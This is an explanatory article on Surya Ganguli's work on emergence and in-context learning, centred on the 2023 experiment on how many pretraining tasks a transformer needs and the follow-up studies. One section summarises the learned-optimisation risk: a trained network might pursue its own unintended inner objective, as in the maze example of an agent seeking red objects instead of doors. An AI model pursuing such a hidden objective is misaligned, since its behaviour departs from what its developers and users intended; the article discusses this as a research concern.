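# Surya Ganguli's research on how in-context learning and new abilities emerge in neural networks

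## In-context learning, emergence and Ganguli's case for a science of AI

Surya Ganguli is an associate professor of applied physics at Stanford University who studies how artificial and biological neural networks develop abilities that nobody programmed into them. He directs the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, which has 17 principal investigators and receives up to $2 million a year from the Simons Foundation. He went from a doctorate in string theory to a postdoc in theoretical neuroscience, according to *Surya Ganguli*, Schmidt Sciences' profile for his 2025 AI2050 senior fellowship.

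### The basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, developers feed it data, measure how wrong its outputs are (the loss), and shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this step many times.

A language model's first and largest round of training is pretraining. The network receives text and must predict the next token, a word or part of one. After "The capital of France is" it should assign a high probability to "Paris"; if it doesn't, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly and moves on to the next passage. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Ganguli (2026) estimates that pretraining uses around ten trillion words of text, compared with roughly a hundred million for a human.

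Most large language models are transformers, whose characteristic part is attention. At each position in the text, the network computes how much to draw on each earlier position. An attention head is a unit that computes one such pattern. Two heads can together predict the next token in a text that contains "A B" and later returns to "A". The first tags every token with the token before it. The second finds the token tagged "comes after A", which is "B", and copies it, so the network outputs "B".

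In-context learning is learning a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, given the prompt "1 gives 3, 2 gives 5, 5 gives 11, 7 gives", a capable model continues with 15, following the rule "double it and add one". In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, a study from Ganguli's group, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a many-dimensional version of this exercise. They found that small transformers pretrained on enough different rules could infer rules absent from their training data.

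Emergence is the appearance of an ability that nobody built in or directly trained for, sometimes abruptly, as data, model size or training grows. One example is arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al. 2022) reports these figures. The Ganguli cited there is Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, not Surya Ganguli.

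Researchers define emergence differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the word for abilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly past some size. Other researchers apply it to anything a model can do without explicit training, whether or not the ability appears suddenly, according to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). In-context learning is emergent in this looser sense, but only an experiment can show whether it also appears suddenly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* also reports an argument that many supposedly sudden abilities result from in-context learning, which improves predictably as models grow, combined with later training to follow instructions. If this is right, a theory of in-context learning would also explain much about those other abilities.

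### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

Developers can forecast a large model's loss fairly well. Loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computing power, which appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes and holds over several orders of magnitude. A company can therefore estimate the loss a bigger training run will reach before paying for it, but it can't tell from this trend whether the resulting model will be able to add three-digit numbers.

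The reason is that the loss is an average over everything in the text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from failing at sums to getting them all right, which cuts the loss on those tokens by 5 units. The average loss drops by only 0.000005, too little to notice on a graph. Deep Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to predict than a particular day.

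Some researchers think the suddenness is largely an artefact of scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises the 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that accuracy is an all-or-nothing measure, and that the jumps flatten out when one looks at the underlying probabilities. For example, if a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴ (treating the digits as independent). That is about 6% at p = 0.5 and about 66% at p = 0.9, so steady improvement on single digits can look like a sudden jump on whole answers. This is a fair point about many published graphs, and it offers forecasters some hope, since they can extrapolate a smooth quantity. They would still have to know which quantity to track and at what value the ability becomes useful.

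The scoring argument also doesn't cover every case. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of public language models with saved copies of the weights from 154 points in training. They compared ten training runs from different random starts at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, they measured the probability of the correct next token. This measure is continuous, so the scoring argument doesn't apply. In the training run they plotted, the probability stayed close to zero and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

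The timing of the jump depended on the model's random initialization. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but every run at the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from a copy of the model saved just after a jump and imposed them on a copy saved just before it. The ability appeared early, which is strong evidence that learning those patterns had been the bottleneck. The result concerns elementary tasks in models with fewer than a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. If it carries over to larger models, a forecast for a single training run would have to give a range of possible times, even with full knowledge of the model's size and data. The total loss can still fall smoothly because many small jumps at different times can add up to a smooth curve.

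In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) says a proper forecast needs a date stated in advance, an error margin, and a count of false alarms on runs where the ability never appears. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds and recorded when each learned to copy repeated material. The formation of the attention head that tags each token with its predecessor gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss was just as accurate at ranking the 30 runs by when the ability appeared, but its median warning was only 50 steps, when the ability was already emerging.

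The longer warning depends on knowing the mechanism beforehand. In a second artificial language, where the same head was useful for another purpose, the alarm went off in all ten runs that Howe had set up so that copying could never develop. Adding a sign from the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. Nobody has a comparable set of precursors for the abilities of frontier models. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, calls the way models gain new capabilities "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

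### The *Daedalus* essay

Ganguli's case for a science of AI starts from condensed matter physics, the study of how large-scale properties arise from many simple parts. Wetness, for example, comes from the interaction of many water molecules, none of which is wet by itself. Ganguli sees the same structure in a neural network, where billions of weights interact during training and produce abilities that no individual weight has. Physicists have spent decades developing mathematics for such systems, and he wants to apply it to AI.

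A physical system moves downhill on an energy landscape as it cools, and a network moves downhill on a loss landscape, with one dimension per weight, as it trains. This comparison has already helped explain why training usually doesn't get stuck in a high valley. Ganguli argues that a valley has to slope upwards in every direction, which is extremely unlikely in a billion dimensions except near the bottom, so elsewhere there is nearly always a way down. If each direction were an independent coin toss, the odds of a valley would be one in two to the power of a billion. Real directions aren't independent, but the intuition still holds.

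That explains why training works, but it falls far short of explaining what a trained network will be able to do. As the essay mentions, the two systems also differ because data drive the movement of a network's weights. Water molecules follow the same laws in every glass, while a network trained on different text becomes a different network. A physics of learning therefore also needs a theory of data, and the Simons Collaboration lists the structure of data among its subjects, along with learning dynamics and architecture.

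Developers obtained AI systems capable of vision, language and reasoning by scaling up networks, data and computing power, a process that Ganguli calls "incredibly nonintuitive and implicit". He finds it alarming that science barely understands the systems' abilities or weaknesses. He usually illustrates the weaknesses with adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier get them completely wrong. Language models have similar weaknesses. In the essay, he therefore writes of a "fierce urgency" to understand such systems better, so that people can build trustworthy and robust AI "aligned with human needs".

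Ganguli borrows a test of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman: we understand a physical system if we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Fluids, for example, obey the Navier-Stokes equations. If we could learn about a flow only by having a computer solve these equations, Ganguli would hesitate to say that anyone understood fluids. But physicists also have exact solutions for special cases, a range of approximations and intuition, and can often predict roughly how a fluid will move.

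For a neural network, solving the equations means training it and seeing what comes out, which is how developers learn most of what they know about a new model. Feynman's test is a demand for prediction, because passing it would require them to say something about the outcome without fully training the network. Ganguli proposes a ladder of approximations, from simple and crude to detailed and accurate, and he names better and more robust networks as the benefit rather than presenting the test as a matter of forecasting. The test is also fairly lenient, since "something" could be a rough statement about typical behaviour. A theory might pass it easily and still not predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Power laws for the loss are an odd case, because they predicted well for years before anyone could derive them from the statistics of language.

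In the essay, which appeared in early 2026, Ganguli observes that humanity went from Newton to Einstein in about ten generations, on a tiny fraction of the text that a language model is trained on, and writes that such generalisation far beyond the training data "remains uniquely human". In November of that year, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, which he found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) both report computer checks that confirm the proof. For mathematics, at least, "uniquely" is now hard to defend, though Ganguli's separate point about the amount of text still stands.

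The essay sketches how machines could find proofs. A language model guesses the next step, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal logic) accepts or rejects it, and the model carries on or backtracks. If the model also trains on each proof it finds, it guesses better and finds the next one faster. Ganguli calls this recursive self-improvement and considers it possible in principle. He concedes that human understanding is "not strictly necessary" when the aim is a working product, provided that people can verify the result. This concession is in slight tension with the rest of his case. His argument for understanding is strongest for general-purpose assistants, because there is no way to check their trustworthiness comparable to checking a proof.

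### What Ganguli says about safety

Ganguli makes similar, fairly restrained remarks elsewhere. In Stanford's *Three reasons why universities are crucial for understanding AI*, he says that the engineering is "way ahead" of the science. He says developers try "a lot of ad hoc stuff" to give language models human values, and it isn't clear to him that they have found the best way. He wants the research done at universities because of the "walls of secrecy" he sees around the frontier companies. For the launch of the Simons Collaboration, he said that "we still fundamentally don't understand what they're doing under the hood". He doesn't forecast a particular ability or put a probability on catastrophe in either text. The only reference to predicting "in advance" comes from his Stanford colleague Eva Silverstein, who was talking about how to build smaller and cheaper networks.

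Raventós and colleagues raise a more specific worry in the introduction to the 2023 paper from his group. They call in-context learning "mysterious, and potentially harmful" because the learning algorithm a transformer runs on its prompt is in neither the architecture nor the training procedure. Engineers choose the algorithm that adjusts the weights, but the algorithm that turns "1 gives 3, 2 gives 5" into a rule came out of pretraining without anyone designing it.

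They cite *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) on the possible harm. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser of this kind, and it could produce a network that is also an optimiser, with its own objective. Nobody specifies that inner objective directly. Training selects for whatever scores well on the training data, and more than one objective may fit. The paper gives the example of an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its training scores are identical either way. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may navigate competently to a red object instead of the door.

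Hubinger and colleagues add that the conditions under which training produces such an optimiser are "very poorly understood", and that knowing them would help people predict where the problem will arise. The 2023 paper by Raventós and colleagues does not show that its transformers are optimisers in this sense. Fitting a rule to a handful of examples need not involve any search or inner goal, and they did not study the mechanism. They studied which known algorithm the transformer's predictions match, which they could measure exactly, and how that changes with the number of tasks in the training data.

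## The 2023 experiment on how many training tasks a transformer needs

Raventós and colleagues asked whether a transformer can learn a task from its prompt if that task was absent from its pretraining data. They were testing the limits of a theory that Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). A document usually has a hidden theme or format, such as a biography, which a model has to infer to predict the next words well. A prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" gives evidence about the format, so the model continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". On this theory, in-context learning means identifying a task that the model already acquired in pretraining. The proof assumes that the prompt's task belongs to the family of pretraining tasks, so it doesn't cover other tasks.

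This is hard to study with real text because nobody can list the tasks in it. Linear regression already provided a cleaner exercise. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each prompt contains input-output pairs from one hidden linear rule, and the transformer has to predict the next output. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues found that transformers trained this way closely match textbook estimators, including ridge regression. But both groups drew a new rule for every prompt, so there was no fixed set of rules to memorise. Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on a limited number of rules and varied that number.

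### The set-up

Each task is a hidden vector w of eight numbers. An input x also has eight numbers, and its target, y = w·x + noise, is the sum of the products of their matching entries plus a random error with variance 0.25. A sequence contains 16 such pairs, all from the same w. The transformer predicts each target using only the pairs that came before it, so it has no examples for the first prediction and 15 for the last. Since w has eight unknowns, the first few examples can't determine it, and a good guess at that stage depends heavily on which tasks were likely before any examples were seen.

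Before training, the researchers drew M task vectors and kept them fixed. They sampled each entry independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. M is the task diversity. Each training sequence used one of these vectors, picked at random, with new inputs and noise, so the same tasks came up repeatedly with different examples.

The main model had 8 layers and followed the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. It trained for 500,000 steps on 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences in all. That is 2 million sequences per task with 64 tasks, and about 3,900 per task with 32,768 tasks.

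The researchers then tested each transformer on new sequences from its M training tasks, and on new tasks from the same Gaussian. They call the latter "fundamentally new", which slightly overstates the difference. The vectors are new, but each is still a linear rule from the distribution that produced the training tasks. The researchers did not test the transformers on other kinds of rules, such as curves.

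### Two ideal predictors

Linear regression is useful mainly because the best possible predictions have exact formulas. A Bayesian predictor starts from a prior, the probabilities assigned to the possible tasks before seeing any examples. It then reweights the tasks by how well they fit the examples and predicts the weighted average of their predictions. If the prior is correct, no other method has a lower expected squared error.

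Suppose first that only the M pretraining tasks can occur, all equally likely. The best predictor is then the memorising estimator, or dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), which estimates w as

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²).

Here wᵢ is the i-th pretraining task, Eᵢ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far, and σ² is the noise variance. A task's weight falls exponentially as Eᵢ grows, so after a few examples one task usually has nearly all the weight.

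Now suppose that w can be any vector drawn from the Gaussian. The best predictor is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs so far, y holds their targets and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least-squares fitting plus a pull towards zero, which comes from the σ²I term and fades as examples accumulate. The pretraining tasks don't appear in the formula at all.

A one-dimensional illustration (not from the paper) shows how much dMMSE and ridge regression can differ. Suppose the pretraining tasks are w = +1 and w = −1, σ² is 0.25, and the true task is a new one, w = 0.5. The prompt gives one noiseless example, x = 1, y = 0.5. The squared errors are 0.25 for the +1 task and 2.25 for the −1 task, so dMMSE puts about 98% of its weight on +1 and estimates w at about 0.96. Ridge regression gives 0.5/1.25 = 0.40. After ten such examples, dMMSE gives about 1.00 and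 ridge about 0.49. The extra examples move ridge closer to the true value and dMMSE further from it, because dMMSE gives weight only to the pretraining tasks, and 0.5 isn't one of them.

If the true task is one of the old ones, dMMSE has the advantage. With w = +1 and the single example x = 1, y = 1, dMMSE estimates w as 0.999 and ridge estimates it as 0.80. Pretraining consists entirely of old tasks, so the training loss always favours dMMSE. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that this is true for every finite M, although the advantage shrinks as M grows.

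The term "non-Bayesian" in the title of the 2023 paper means only that the transformer departs from the prior given by its M pretraining tasks. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a Gaussian prior. A workshop version from earlier that year, *The Effects of Pretraining Task Diversity on In-Context Learning of Ridge Regression* (2023), described both behaviours as Bayesian estimators with different priors, and *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also treats them that way. So the experiment is not evidence against Bayesian accounts of in-context learning in general.

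### From memorising to ridge regression

With up to about 64 (2⁶) training tasks, the transformer's error closely follows that of dMMSE. The transformer does as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones, as expected from the theory of Xie and colleagues.

Above 2⁶ tasks, the transformer moves from dMMSE towards ridge regression. Its error on new tasks falls well below that of dMMSE, but its error on the training tasks is higher than it needs to be. This higher error is surprising because training minimizes only the error on the training tasks. Xie and colleagues assume that a model with enough data and capacity fits its pretraining distribution exactly, but these transformers don't.

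Even thousands of training tasks don't resemble the full Gaussian closely enough for memorising them to explain the transformer's performance on new tasks. At 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, dMMSE is still clearly worse than ridge on new tasks, while the transformer is about as good as ridge. dMMSE does worse because a typical new task is not close enough to any of the training tasks. By a rough calculation, the nearest of the 32,768 is still about 0.9 away, when a typical task vector has a length of about 2.8.

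The researchers next gave the transformers more data without adding tasks, by raising the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and then 1,024. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra data made the transformers more specialised in those tasks. With 2¹⁵ or more, it brought their predictions closer to ridge regression and improved their performance on new tasks. The task diversity threshold therefore lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks.

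Raventós and colleagues infer a phase transition from how the results change as the amount of data increases. For any fixed amount of data, performance changes smoothly as M grows from dozens of tasks to tens of thousands, so no graph in the paper shows a jump. But when the distance from ridge regression is plotted against M, with one curve for each amount of data, the curves cross near the threshold. More data raises the distance below the crossing and lowers it above, so the curves get steeper as data increases. If this continued indefinitely, the limit would be a step from pure dMMSE to pure ridge. Physicists use the same method, called finite-size scaling, to locate phase transitions in materials from simulations too small to show a true discontinuity.

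The extrapolation is a long one, since the main model's data grew only by a factor of four. The inferred limit also describes the solution that training finds rather than the one that minimises the loss. dMMSE has the lowest training loss at every finite M, so a transformer that reached the true minimum would memorise on both sides of the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues, among others, later examined whether transformers above the threshold would eventually reach that minimum.

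### Checks on the transition

The researchers tested whether transformers trained on many tasks look like ridge regression only because they haven't had time to memorise. They doubled the number of steps to a million, keeping the original 256 sequences per step, and the curves crossed at the same number of tasks. They also found that the behaviour depends on the total number of sequences, with the same results from 250,000 steps of 512, 500,000 steps of 256 and a million steps of 128.

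They then trained a smaller, 4-layer model on up to eight times its original data, over 2 million steps. Its threshold was lower, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and the extra data did not change it. Above the threshold, the learning curves looked very much like those of a model that received a new task with every sequence and so had nothing to memorise.

In the long runs, a small model trained on few tasks first approaches ridge regression, comes closest at some step t*, and then turns towards dMMSE. Up to 2¹⁰ tasks, t* grows in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling M roughly doubles t*. Beyond 2¹⁰ tasks, the model was still approaching ridge regression when the run ended at 2 million steps, although the power law predicted an earlier turn. Raventós and colleagues take this as a sign that the learning dynamics really differ between these two ranges.

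This is decent but not conclusive evidence against simple undertraining. The break comes slightly below the small model's threshold. The researchers also note that their runs were finite and that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, shrank to zero by the end. Such a schedule could make a slow turn towards memorising late in training hard to see.

The researchers also tested the transformer on tasks between old ones. They took pairs of training vectors and moved gradually from one to the other, adjusting the length so that the vectors in the middle weren't unusually short. The midpoint is a new task far from both ends. With 2⁵ training tasks, the transformer matched dMMSE along the whole path and did poorly in the middle. With 2¹⁰, it did better than dMMSE in the middle but worse than ridge. With 2¹⁵, it was as good as ridge along the whole path.

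A more modest explanation of the good results is that the transformer memorises its tasks imprecisely. A blurred memory of thousands of points might look enough like a Gaussian to work on new tasks. To test this, the researchers built a smoothed dMMSE, which replaces each remembered task with a small Gaussian cloud around it, and chose the cloud width that performed best on new tasks. The smoothed version did better than plain dMMSE, but from 2¹³ tasks onwards the transformer beat it. This rules out uniform blurring, but not every kind of imperfect memory.

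Two further results support the view that the transformers above the threshold have found the general solution. First, the researchers averaged the weights of a small model trained on M tasks with those of a model trained on unlimited tasks, and measured the loss of the averaged model. For M below 2¹³, its loss was much higher than that of either original model, which suggests that the two are in separate valleys of the loss landscape. From about 2¹³ tasks, its loss was only slightly higher, so the two models probably share a valley.

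For the second result, the researchers drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Ridge regression is no longer the best predictor for these tasks, so they used a transformer trained on unlimited Laplace tasks as the benchmark. The threshold again fell between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, and above it more data brought performance on new tasks closer to the benchmark. It seems, then, that transformers learn the distribution behind the tasks, at least for these two distributions, rather than just having a built-in bias toward ridge regression.

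### What moves the threshold

Harder problems need more tasks, but not dramatically more. With 8, 16 and 32 numbers in each vector, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, so it doubled whenever the dimension doubled. (The researchers used a larger, 12-layer model here, lengthened the prompts in step with the dimension, and kept the ratio of signal to noise constant.)

This takes few tasks relative to the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with the dimension. The signs of a vector's entries alone can form 256 patterns in 8 dimensions and about 4.3 billion in 32. A set of 2¹⁶ training tasks can include at most one in 65,536 of the 32-dimensional patterns. At 2²⁰ tasks, about a million, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while dMMSE fell further behind as the dimension grew.

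The threshold also depends on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step and so discourages complicated solutions. The threshold fell consistently as the researchers increased weight decay over three orders of magnitude, but the transformers above it then matched ridge regression less closely. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in ordinary training has a similar implicit effect, though they don't identify what it is. This would help explain why a transformer learns ridge regression when dMMSE has the lower loss.

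If anything, increasing model size made the general solution harder to reach. Making the small model deeper or wider raised its threshold, presumably because a bigger network can memorise more tasks. Widening the main model had no visible effect, and the researchers guess that it was already big enough for capacity to stop mattering. These results are nearly the opposite of the familiar account that abilities appear once a model gets large enough. Once past the threshold, however, the bigger models did match ridge regression more accurately.

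The paper gives no way to predict the threshold, which is its main limitation for forecasting. Raventós and colleagues found the threshold by training separate transformers on different numbers of tasks (M) and looking for where the curves cross. They could do this because each run took only about four hours on one of Google's TPU machines and they had exact formulas for both ideal predictors. The doubling with dimension suggests a guess of around 2¹⁷ tasks for 64 dimensions, but they didn't test it. Any such guess would also hold only for a particular model and training recipe, since weight decay and model size both shift the threshold.

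### What it may mean for language models

Raventós and colleagues conclude fairly firmly that both the size and the diversity of the training data have to grow to produce good in-context learning. Below the threshold, extra data on the same tasks made their transformers worse at new ones. On this evidence, a developer who doubled a dataset by collecting more of the same could get a lower training loss but a less adaptable model.

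They also suggest, more tentatively, that language models may be able to solve many tasks that differ a lot from anything common in their training text, since a moderate number of tasks was enough in regression. This inference is much weaker because the regression tasks all have the same form and differ only in eight numbers, whereas translating a sentence and fixing a computer program have much less in common. The experiment gives little evidence about whether practice on one kind of task helps with another.

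The researchers acknowledge that they lack a definition of a task in ordinary text. In their experiment each task is a vector, so the tasks are easy to count. On a web page it isn't clear whether translation from French is one task, or whether translating legal French and translating restaurant menus are two. They call for research into how to define a task and how to make text more diverse by that definition. Until someone can count the tasks in text, nobody can compare M with a threshold, even if language models have one.

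## Later studies of why the threshold appears and whether it lasts

Above the threshold, the transformers in the 2023 experiment learned ridge regression, although memorising their training tasks would have given a lower loss. Other groups have since run similar experiments, mostly with smaller models, to find out why. Some doubt that the transformers would keep using ridge regression if they were trained for long enough, and one group has tested tasks from regions excluded from the training data.

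### Why training passes over a lower loss

Ridge regression is the same short formula for any number of tasks. dMMSE needs a formula plus a table of all M task vectors, so it takes more information to specify as M grows. If training tends towards solutions that take little information to specify, it could reach ridge regression first even though dMMSE fits the training data better.

Wurgaft and colleagues turned this idea into an equation. They trained small transformers on regression and on two other exercises: predicting the next ball drawn from an urn, and labelling an item that had appeared earlier in the prompt. After a short initial period, the transformers behaved like a memorising predictor, a generalising predictor or a mixture of the two. The memorising predictor's share of the mixture is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

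η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) ln 2.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the two predictors. In theory, a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, but there is no general way to calculate that length. The researchers instead estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and stored data with four standard compression programs and taking the smallest size. They fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' predictions.

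Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, which favours the general solution. The loss term grows with N and increasingly favours memorising. With more tasks, the memorising solution needs a longer table and ΔL shrinks, and both changes delay the switch to memorising.

With three fitted numbers for each set of 11 training runs, the equation reproduced the regression transformers' predictions with an average R² of 0.97 (1 would be perfect). This is impressive, but it is closer to interpolation than to forecasting, because the researchers fitted the equation to 80% of the combinations of training time and task number, spread across the whole range, and tested it on the rest. They also tested it only on training tasks. In three of the classification conditions, they had to multiply the general predictor's complexity by five to get a good fit.

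Carroll and colleagues derived a similar trade-off from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that applies to neural networks. After n examples, a solution with average loss L has a penalty of roughly nL + λ ln n, where λ is the local learning coefficient, approximately the number of weights the solution actually uses. Because n grows much faster than ln n, the penalty can be lower for a simple solution at first and for a more accurate one later.

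Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the regression exercise. With up to 128 tasks, the transformers ended up close to dMMSE, the memorising solution, and with 362 or more, close to ridge regression. The threshold is therefore about a hundredth of that for the main 2023 model, which shows how much it depends on the network and the training recipe. With 16 to 128 tasks, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then turned towards dMMSE. The estimated λ of dMMSE rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where this change of direction appeared, as the theory predicts. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, which the theory doesn't predict. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these transformers had memorised their tasks incompletely.

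The trade-off restores a Bayesian account, but over strategies rather than tasks. Raventós and colleagues showed that their transformers don't follow the prior given by the M training tasks, and that finding stands. Wurgaft and colleagues put a prior on the two strategies, with more probability on the simpler one, and treat pretraining as evidence that gradually shifts the balance. They conclude, cautiously, that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian under these assumptions.

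The match to Bayesian behaviour is only approximate. A strict Bayesian would count every example at full weight, which means α = 0. When the researchers removed α from the equation, it predicted memorisation far too early, and when they removed β, the penalty for complexity became far too strong. At a constant learning rate, some transformers also levelled off before they had fully memorised their tasks, although the theory predicts full memorisation.

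A preference for simplicity fits the 2023 finding that weight decay lowered the threshold while extra width raised it in the small model. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found that wider networks memorised more, and the fitted value of β fell as width increased.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) solved a simplified model in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. Linear attention leaves out a transformer's normalisation steps and fully connected layers, and their version has only one trainable matrix, with about d² entries, where d is the number of entries in a task vector. They calculated the model's errors in the limit of very large d, with the number of tasks and the prompt length growing in proportion to d and the number of training sequences in proportion to d². Parts of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations agree with it.

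They measured memorising as the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. With long prompts and plenty of data, this gap shrinks steadily as tasks are added and reaches zero when the number of tasks equals d. To close the same gap, dMMSE would need a number of tasks that grows exponentially with d.

Taken literally, the linear-attention result would put the transition at 8 tasks in 8 dimensions, whereas the main 2023 transformer needed more than 16,000. The two figures measure different things, since the 2023 threshold marks where extra data stops pulling a transformer towards dMMSE. Linear attention also can't compute dMMSE's exponential weights, so it can't memorise tasks in that way. The predicted proportionality to d does match the doubling that Raventós and colleagues observed.

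Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with d = 20, 40 and 80 dimensions, and the gap closed at slightly fewer than d tasks. But these transformers made thousands of passes over a fixed dataset, which contained only 4,000 sequences at d = 20. The transformers in the 2023 experiment received new sequences at every step, as language models mostly do.

### Whether the general solution lasts

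The trade-off is bad news for the idea of a permanent general solution. At any finite M, memorising has some advantage in loss, and that advantage keeps adding up as training continues. Sooner or later it should outweigh any fixed penalty for complexity. Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which the balance tips:

N* = [(K_mem^β − K_gen^β) ln 2 / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, for instance, doubling the ratio inside the brackets would quadruple N*. Adding tasks raises the ratio's numerator and lowers its denominator, so N* grows more than proportionally with M.

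Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this faster growth in the urn exercise. They trained transformers for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, but for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. These last two transformers took even longer to switch than the equation predicted.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the 2023 result, using transformers trained on 256 and 512 regression tasks. During training, these transformers moved closer to both ridge regression and dMMSE, but approached dMMSE faster. The researchers say this refutes the claim that transformers above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression. That conclusion is too strong, because an untrained transformer is far from both predictors and can approach both for a long time, and the 512-task transformer had not yet turned away from ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues expect it to do so, but say this may take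 very long training.

The best evidence in the 2023 data that the threshold lasts is the length of the training runs. Raventós and colleagues trained their small model on up to about a billion sequences without any shift in its threshold, while Wurgaft and colleagues trained each regression transformer on 12.8 million. Raventós and colleagues also found a break in the timing of the turn away from ridge regression, which supports a lasting threshold too. Their M^0.47 law below the break doesn't contradict the faster-than-linear growth of N*, because the law describes when a transformer starts to turn away from ridge regression and N* marks when it is halfway to memorising.

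However, even a billion sequences may be too few to reveal a slow return to memorising. If N* grew tenfold with each doubling of M, the eightfold increase in data that Raventós and colleagues gave the small model would move an apparent threshold by less than one doubling. They located the threshold only to within a factor of two, so they could have missed the change. Carroll and colleagues also saw transformers that never left ridge regression. They considered limited capacity, too little training, a gradual loss of the ability to learn, and a real difference between Bayesian inference and gradient training as explanations, but reached no firm conclusion.

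Measuring the time to memorising at many values of M, in long runs whose learning rate doesn't fall to zero, would help show whether there is a true threshold or the return is merely slow. With a true threshold, the time would grow towards infinity as M approaches a particular value, whereas a slow return would take longer and longer but stay finite at every M. Another useful test would be to start a transformer from weights that already memorise a smaller set of tasks and add more tasks gradually. If it still fails to memorise them all, the obstacle is probably capacity rather than the difficulty of finding the solution.

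Nguyen and Nallamala (2025), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, examined whether limited capacity explains the threshold. Their small transformer could memorise each item's label in its weights or copy the label from the prompt. Nallamala, who gave a talk on this line of work as Gautam Reddy, reports in *A kinetic theory for the transition from memorization to in-context generalization* that the parts of the network responsible for memorising and for generalising learn largely independently, and that their relative speeds determine whether the network memorises or generalises. More tasks slow down memorising until the network learns to generalise first.

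In this account, the threshold is the outcome of a race, but the behavior that wins need not last, and the theory also covers cases in which in-context learning later fades. Close to the threshold, the trained networks fall into two distinct groups, so even a forecast based on the exact number of tasks could at best give the odds of each outcome.

### How new the new tasks are

The new tasks in the 2023 experiment came from the same Gaussian distribution as the training tasks. The training tasks pointed in all directions, so no region of the task space was missing from the training data.

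Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a region of possible tasks out of training. Their tasks were unit vectors in ten dimensions, which form the surface of a sphere. They trained each transformer only on tasks within a set angle of a chosen pole, from 15° up to 180° (the whole sphere). Each sequence used a new task from this cap, so the number of training tasks was practically unlimited. They then tested the transformers on tasks from narrow bands of the sphere, all the way to the opposite pole.

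Transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it, while those trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere. Adding noise with variance 0.25 to the targets moved the transition to about 135°. When the prompt contained only a few examples, the transformers trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares on tasks from their own cap.

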